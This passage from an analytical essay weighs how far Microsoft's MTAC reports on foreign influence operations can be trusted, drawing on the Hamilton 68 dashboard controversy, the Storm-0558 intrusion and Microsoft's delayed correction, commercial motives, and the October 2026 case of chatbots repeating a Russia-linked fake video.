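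DiResta found the same pattern in 2026. X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which only about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Politicians still began to talk as if all 200,000 had been stirring up opposition to data centres. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. DiResta is defending the kind of work she used to do, but she supports her argument with figures. She worries that people can use an inflated foreign threat to dismiss what their fellow citizens really think.

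MTAC's analysts have often drawn the same distinction, as in their April 2024 finding that AI content had little reach. In the September 2023 report, Microsoft described more than 1,800 accounts that had attacked Safeguard Defenders, a Spanish human rights group, in several languages and on sites including Chess.com and Rotten Tomatoes. It added that the posts "rarely garner meaningful engagement".

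Microsoft was less careful in the subtitle of the same report, where it claims an increase in the "effectiveness" of threats from East Asia. The report's largest audience figure, a combined following of at least 103 million, is for influencers tied to Chinese state media who post mostly harmless lifestyle videos. That total may count the same person more than once, and following an influencer doesn't mean believing a political claim.

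In the 2025 edition, Microsoft wrote that AI had made influence operations "more effective" but gave no audience figures there to support the claim. A second chart, beside the count, scores AI content by country for sophistication and impact on scales from 0 to 10. Microsoft defines impact as a combination of reach, persistence and the "potential stakes" of the content, so a fake about a nuclear accident could presumably earn points for its subject even if nobody had watched it. Microsoft did not publish the weights, and none of the components measures a change of opinion.

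The evidence of low impact has limits too. Twitter's data from 2022 predate the wide use of generative AI, and likes are a poor measure of the audience reached in some newer ways. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-made video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it. The video's view count would not include voters who got the story from a chatbot. It is unknown how many did, or whether it affected them. DiResta's October 2026 article also treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

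### The commercial motive

Microsoft sells security software, so it may gain when customers are frightened. This was part of the complaint in 2022, and the company's later publications give it some support. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), the blog post that launched the 2025 edition, moves directly from attackers' use of AI, including in influence operations, to Microsoft's own use of AI to "spot threats, close detection gaps, catch phishing attempts". The report's takeaways include "AI-powered defense is essential". In the section on Chinese news websites, Microsoft credited its product Microsoft Defender Threat Intelligence with helping its researchers find more of the network.

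But this motive fits reports on hacking much better than it fits MTAC's work. A company that reads about stolen passwords can buy software to protect its accounts. No comparable product stops a staged video from spreading on Telegram. MTAC's reports probably help Microsoft's business only indirectly, if at all, by earning goodwill from governments that are also customers and by making Microsoft look like a responsible protector of elections.

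Microsoft sells both generative AI and AI defences, so its commercial interest alone doesn't show which way its reports lean. Critics may suspect it of exaggerating AI propaganda to sell the defences, but lurid stories about AI fakes are bad publicity for the technology and could bring regulation, which gives Microsoft a reason to play the danger down. A full account of the operation behind the Talarico video, for example, would have to include the behaviour of Microsoft's own AI tools, which is awkward for the company.

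Other evidence counts against simple fearmongering. Microsoft has customers and staff in China, and accusing Beijing puts some of that business at risk, although the company has far more to lose in the United States. Stronger evidence is that MTAC has published findings that are useless as advertising. A company interested only in alarm would probably not have announced in an election year that the feared wave of deepfake deception had not arrived. On Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast in October 2025, Crane Hassold spoke of a "boogeyman of AI", though he was discussing attacks in general, not propaganda.

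The commercial motive is more likely to influence what Microsoft emphasises than to make it invent operations. In 2023 Microsoft put "effectiveness" on the report's cover and the campaign that almost nobody noticed on page 10. Its 2025 chart showing a steep rise made headlines around the world, but had no audience figures beside it. Rid's remark about MSTIC is also consistent with this, since he trusted the investigators but objected to what the company had done with their work.

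Giving outsiders access to the data would help more than any argument about motives. DiResta says platforms used to give researchers posts from the networks they had removed, and the researchers sometimes confirmed the platform's account and sometimes did not. She wants people with no stake in the outcome to do this again for companies such as X and OpenAI. Microsoft could publish a list of archived links to the roughly 200 samples from July 2025, with dates, suspected sponsors and confidence levels. The samples were already on media platforms, so the list would reveal little about MTAC's methods. Others could then check what Microsoft counts as a sample, how many people saw each one, and how good the evidence is for blaming a particular government.

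## Doubts about the source: Hamilton 68 and Microsoft's security record

Because Microsoft keeps much of its evidence private, readers have to decide how far to trust the people who hold it. Two episodes make some readers reluctant to trust them. Before he ran MTAC, Clint Watts helped create the Hamilton 68 dashboard, which Twitter's staff considered badly wrong. In April 2024, a US review board found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate explanation of a serious hack on its website for more than six months.

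### How Hamilton 68 worked

Hamilton 68 went online on 2 August 2017. The Washington Times (2017) listed its developers as Watts, the researchers J.M. Berger and Andrew Weisburd, Jonathon Morgan of the company New Knowledge, and Laura Rosenberger of the Alliance for Securing Democracy. The Alliance, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, also supplied money and logistical support.

The site showed which hashtags, topics and links about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting, but it did not name the accounts. The German Marshall Fund's launch post, *Hamilton 68*, explains how the team chose them. The team looked for users at the centre of networks that spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. It also mapped the followers of openly pro-Russian users and picked out a large network that tweeted the same themes. Finally, it added accounts that seemed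 to be automated and that boosted other accounts with links to Russian operations.

These methods find accounts that behave like Russian propaganda accounts, and someone in Ohio who sincerely admires Russian policy may behave the same way. Rosenberger and Berger acknowledged this in the post, writing that Russia controlled some of the accounts directly while others belonged to people who repeated Russian themes "on their own initiative". They did not say how many accounts were of each kind, and outsiders could not work it out because the list was secret. Meduza (2017), an independent Russian news site, criticised the secrecy within a day.

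Journalists still regularly used the dashboard as a source on "Russian bots". After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, the New York Times reported that a Russian "bot" army had pounced on the news, and it identified Morgan as one of the researchers behind Hamilton 68. A week after the shooting, CJR's *Are Russian trolls behind everything?* (2018) called the extent and influence of this activity unclear. Watts himself soon told BuzzFeed that he was not "convinced on this bot thing" and that the story was "overdone", according to FPRI's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation* (2018). The Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018.

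### What Twitter's staff found

Matt Taibbi, one of the journalists who worked on the Twitter Files, made the fullest case against Hamilton 68. He published it on 27 January 2023 as a Twitter Files thread and a longer Racket News article, both titled *Move Over, Jayson Blair*.

The dashboard tracked its accounts by repeatedly requesting their data from Twitter. In late 2017 Twitter's staff used those requests to reconstruct the secret list of 644 accounts. Only 36, under 6 percent, were registered in Russia, and many of those had ties to RT, which was openly connected to the Russian state. About 86 percent of the accounts were English-language. Most belonged to what the staff called "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Between a fifth and a third were spammy or nearly inactive accounts that had little reach and did not amplify the real ones.

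In internal emails, one Twitter employee described the accounts as "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, complained that Hamilton 68 passed off "legitimate right-leaning accounts" as Russian bots. He proposed giving the Alliance an ultimatum: "you release the list or we do". His colleagues Emily Horne and Carlos Monje advised against a public fight, so Twitter privately tried to steer reporters away from Hamilton 68, with little success.

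Twitter also failed to persuade politicians. In January 2018, accounts used the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo to call for the publication of a Republican memo about FBI surveillance. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Twitter's staff warned an aide to Senator Richard Blumenthal that they did not believe bots were behind the hashtag. Blumenthal still published a letter blaming Russian agents.

Taibbi also contacted people on the list, including Dave Shestokas, a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution, and Joe Lauria, the editor of Consortium News. None had known about the list. Taibbi concluded that Hamilton 68 was "a scam" rather than "faulty science."

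The first half of that conclusion is too generous. The interviews and the reconstructed list leave little doubt that the dashboard presented many ordinary people's opinions as part of a Russian influence network, which is faulty science. The second half goes further than his evidence, because the emails are Twitter's and show what its staff thought of the project, not what Watts and his colleagues believed when they built it.

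The figure of 36 accounts may also be too low, because a covert operator would avoid registering an account in Russia if he could. Twitter was not good at finding such accounts in 2017. By late October of that year, its staff had reviewed 2,500 accounts by hand and connected 17 with Russia. A year later, the company released data on more than 3,800 accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. Roth's team may therefore have missed some Russian accounts on the list, but it would have had to miss hundreds to vindicate the dashboard.

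### The Alliance's reply

The Alliance responded with a fact sheet, and Taibbi's follow-up in Racket News, *Responding to Hamilton 68*, treats the fact sheet as Watts's response too. Taibbi complained that the Alliance and the German Marshall Fund had ignored his questions before publication.

According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet*, the project never claimed that all the accounts were bots or Russians. It tracked accounts linked "wittingly or unwittingly" to Russian influence activities, and an earlier clarification had stated that some were in Russia "but many are not". The Alliance blamed journalists, pundits and lawmakers for dropping these qualifications. It said its staff had repeatedly corrected them, for example when people wrongly claimed that a hashtag supporting the Fox News host Laura Ingraham originated in Russia.

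The Alliance also defended the data, saying that the accounts' most used hashtags and phrases concerned Ukraine, Russia and Syria on almost every day, and that they linked to RT more than any other site when tweeting about Syria or Ukraine. Twitter's later releases contained over 5,000 mentions of #ReleaseTheMemo by accounts that Twitter itself had tied to foreign operations. The Alliance conceded that such accounts had probably made up "a very, very small percentage" of the total.

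Much of this is fair, since the qualifications were there from the first day and Taibbi gives them too little weight. But the Alliance did not stick to them. The launch post describes the list as aiming at "a representative snapshot of Russia's English-language influence operations on Twitter", while a later clarification warned readers not to treat the data as representative. The German Marshall Fund's *A View from the Digital Trenches*, a review of the dashboard's first year, calls the 600 accounts "connected to Kremlin influence operations" and then discusses what "Russian-linked accounts" wrote about Senator John McCain's health. A reporter who turned that into "Russian accounts attack McCain" would have been careless, but the Alliance's own wording made that mistake easier.

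The fact sheet's most damaging admission is that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts". The reason given for keeping the list secret also changed, which is awkward. Rosenberger and the Alliance's co-founder Jamie Fly originally said that Russia would shut the accounts down if it saw the list, while the fact sheet cites the need to protect the account holders from exposure and harassment. Both reasons may be genuine, but the second makes sense only if many of the accounts belonged to real people. The Alliance's replacement, Hamilton 2.0, avoided the problem by tracking only accounts that were openly official or state-backed.

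### From Watts to MTAC

Taibbi aimed his charge at Watts, the Alliance and the press. His January 2023 articles do not mention Microsoft, although Watts had been working there for half a year. Nor does a later one, Racket News' *CTI Files #4*, which counts 279 references to the dashboard on MSNBC, where Watts was a contributor. The Washington Times also criticised the dashboard without mentioning MTAC. To use Hamilton 68 against MTAC, a critic has to argue that Watts brought the dashboard's methods with him to Microsoft, which these articles do not do.

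Taibbi's later article relies heavily on association. He brings up an Alabama Senate race in which New Knowledge was involved in creating a false impression that Russian accounts backed the Republican candidate, but he does not show that Watts took part. He also counts Renée DiResta, the researcher who found tiny audiences for many foreign fakes, among the key figures in Hamilton 68. She was research director at New Knowledge, but he offers no evidence beyond her job that she worked on the dashboard. In any case, her figures on the 2022 midterms come from data that Twitter released.

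The two methods are easier to compare than the people.

| | Hamilton 68 | MTAC |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | A network of about 600 accounts, taken together | A particular video, website or group |
| **Selection** | Largely by algorithm, without a review of every account | By analysts, who weigh several kinds of evidence |
| **Published material** | Totals for hashtags, topics and links; no account names | Named websites, descriptions of videos, screenshots; few account names |
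| **Stated certainty** | General warnings that some accounts were real users | Low, moderate or high confidence, but often no rating at all |
| **What outsiders can check** | Almost nothing about the accounts | The named sites and stories, but often not the link to a government |
| **What others found** | Twitter's staff rejected the Russian label for most accounts | US and French agencies agreed with several major attributions |

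The first row matters most. Hamilton 68 combined RT, possible trolls and a Chicago lawyer in one total, so nobody could tell whose behaviour a trending hashtag reflected. MTAC's account of Storm-1516 distinguishes the Russian group that plants a story from the Americans who repost it, and describes the Americans as probably unaware of its origin. Errors in such a report are also easier to find, because the owner of a website that MTAC wrongly names can point out the mistake.

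The comparison with Hamilton 68 is less favourable to MTAC where its reports are vague. The September 2023 accusation about Chinese AI images rested largely on a resemblance to known Chinese accounts. Hamilton 68 relied on similar reasoning, which could mistake a real person with similar opinions for a foreign agent. MTAC's practice of identifying actors by their style carries some of the same risk.

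Watts's record therefore gives readers good reason to ask MTAC for account lists and confidence levels, and to be wary when it provides neither. But his record is weak grounds for doubting that Russia was behind the Harris hit-and-run video, which US intelligence also blamed on Russia. How well MTAC's reports have held up since it joined Microsoft in 2022 is better evidence of its reliability than a dashboard that closed four years earlier.

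### The Storm-0558 intrusion

The objection to Microsoft itself comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a US panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents. In April 2024 it published a report on a 2023 break-in by Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to China.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558 got in. When somebody logs in to a Microsoft service, the company issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key so that its other systems will accept it. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could forge tokens in other people's names. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, the forged tokens also gave access to government and company mailboxes.

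Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic system to replace them and no alarm for keys that were too old.

From May 2023 the hackers read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. Their victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion on 15 June with the help of an alert it had built using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra.

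The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had not noticed the theft of the key and had let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network. The board was also troubled by a separate break-in, disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian intelligence hackers accessed Microsoft's corporate email and source code.

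None of this is evidence that MTAC blames the wrong countries. Protecting keys and tracing fake news sites are different jobs, and the board did not examine MTAC's work. The board agreed with Microsoft about who was responsible, describing Storm-0558 as affiliated with China. It cited Google, which had linked at least one entity tied to the group to the hackers behind a Chinese campaign against Google in 2009.

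Poor security could indirectly harm MTAC's work. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that the Russian hackers had first searched its email for information about themselves. A government that knew how Microsoft recognised its operations could change its habits or plant misleading clues. But there is no public evidence that anyone has done this to MTAC, and the board did not raise the possibility.

### The post that Microsoft did not correct

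The board's fifth finding is more relevant to MTAC because it concerns how Microsoft reports on its own investigations. On 6 September 2023 the company published a post that appeared to explain the theft. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a snapshot of its memory, a "crash dump", which wrongly included the key. Staff had then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers could have reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this route only "the most probable mechanism". But it presented the key's presence in the snapshot as a finding of its investigation, although it had never found a snapshot containing the key and had established only that one was technically possible.

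Microsoft realised soon after publication that the post contained errors. It told the board in November 2023 but left the post unchanged, and described the errors as "not material". Asked in writing about its plans, it replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice. On 5 March 2024, after several more questions, it promised an update in the "near future", and on 12 March it added a correction. By the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

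The board rejected the claim that the errors were immaterial. Customers who believed the post would have thought Microsoft had found and closed the hole, when the hackers might still have had a way in.

The case also shows how much outsiders depend on a company's proprietary evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify Microsoft's claims of earlier activity because the British victims did not have the premium logs. The US cybersecurity agency could not reproduce the forgery without the stolen key. The security company Wiz did conduct a limited review and concluded that the key could give access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported.

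The board did not connect any of this with MTAC, so the comparison here is an inference. Microsoft published the post in the same month as the accusation about Chinese AI images, and both texts claim more than the published evidence supports. The post presented the investigators' theory about the key as a finding. Thomas Rid had suspected a similar problem in Microsoft's Ukraine report.

The episode is weak evidence that any particular MTAC attribution is wrong. The post dealt with Microsoft's own failure, and a company has a much stronger motive to reassure its customers about that than to accuse the wrong government of making a video. MTAC's analysts also had no known part in writing the post.

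Microsoft's security record is better evidence of how the company would handle a wrong attribution than of whether MTAC has made one. A government board with access to the company's staff took four months to get Microsoft to correct a statement it had already admitted was inaccurate. No such body questions MTAC. If its analysts discovered that they had wrongly attributed a network to Iran, readers could not count on hearing about it, so the absence of a retraction is little reassurance.

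The US government released the board's report on 2 April 2024, MTAC published a report on Chinese influence operations two days later, and some coverage mentioned both. Nobody has produced evidence that Microsoft chose the date to draw attention away from the board's report. MTAC's previous report on East Asia had appeared seven months earlier, and another was due at about that time.

### Microsoft's reply and later events

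In his written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report, including the uncorrected post. He also said that Microsoft would make security part of performance reviews across the company. The company had already started a wider programme of repairs, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reported that at the hearing on 13 June he accepted blame at times but also deflected criticism of the company's practices. He also urged the government to impose consequences on states that hack American systems.

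The promised changes concern products and staff incentives. They may well make another key theft less likely, but they do not require Microsoft to publish more of MTAC's evidence or correct its reports within a set time.

The CSRB had no chance to check on them before the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Six months later, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organisations that ran it on their own servers, including US government agencies. Microsoft had issued fixes earlier that month, but the attackers found ways around them.

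The SharePoint attacks are a reason to doubt that the reforms had worked. Like the Storm-0558 breach, they are almost no evidence of how well Microsoft identifies attackers. Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups and a third group that it judged, with medium confidence, to be based in China. Microsoft's hacking researchers, not MTAC, gave that confidence rating, but it is the kind of qualification that MTAC's method calls for and MTAC's reports often lack.

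In October 2026 the problem extended to disinformation, MTAC's own subject, when Microsoft's Copilot assistant was one of the AI tools that repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video about James Talarico, the Senate candidate in Texas. In effect, Copilot helped spread disinformation, as unwitting Americans do in MTAC's account of Storm-1516.

Critics could reasonably ask why Microsoft, which employs specialists in Russian fakes, distributed one. It is not publicly known whether MTAC had identified the video by then, or whether it could have warned the people who run Copilot. Either MTAC was slow to identify the video, or it had identified it but no warning reached the product in time. Both would be failures to use MTAC's knowledge to protect Microsoft's customers, but they would not make its attributions less accurate.
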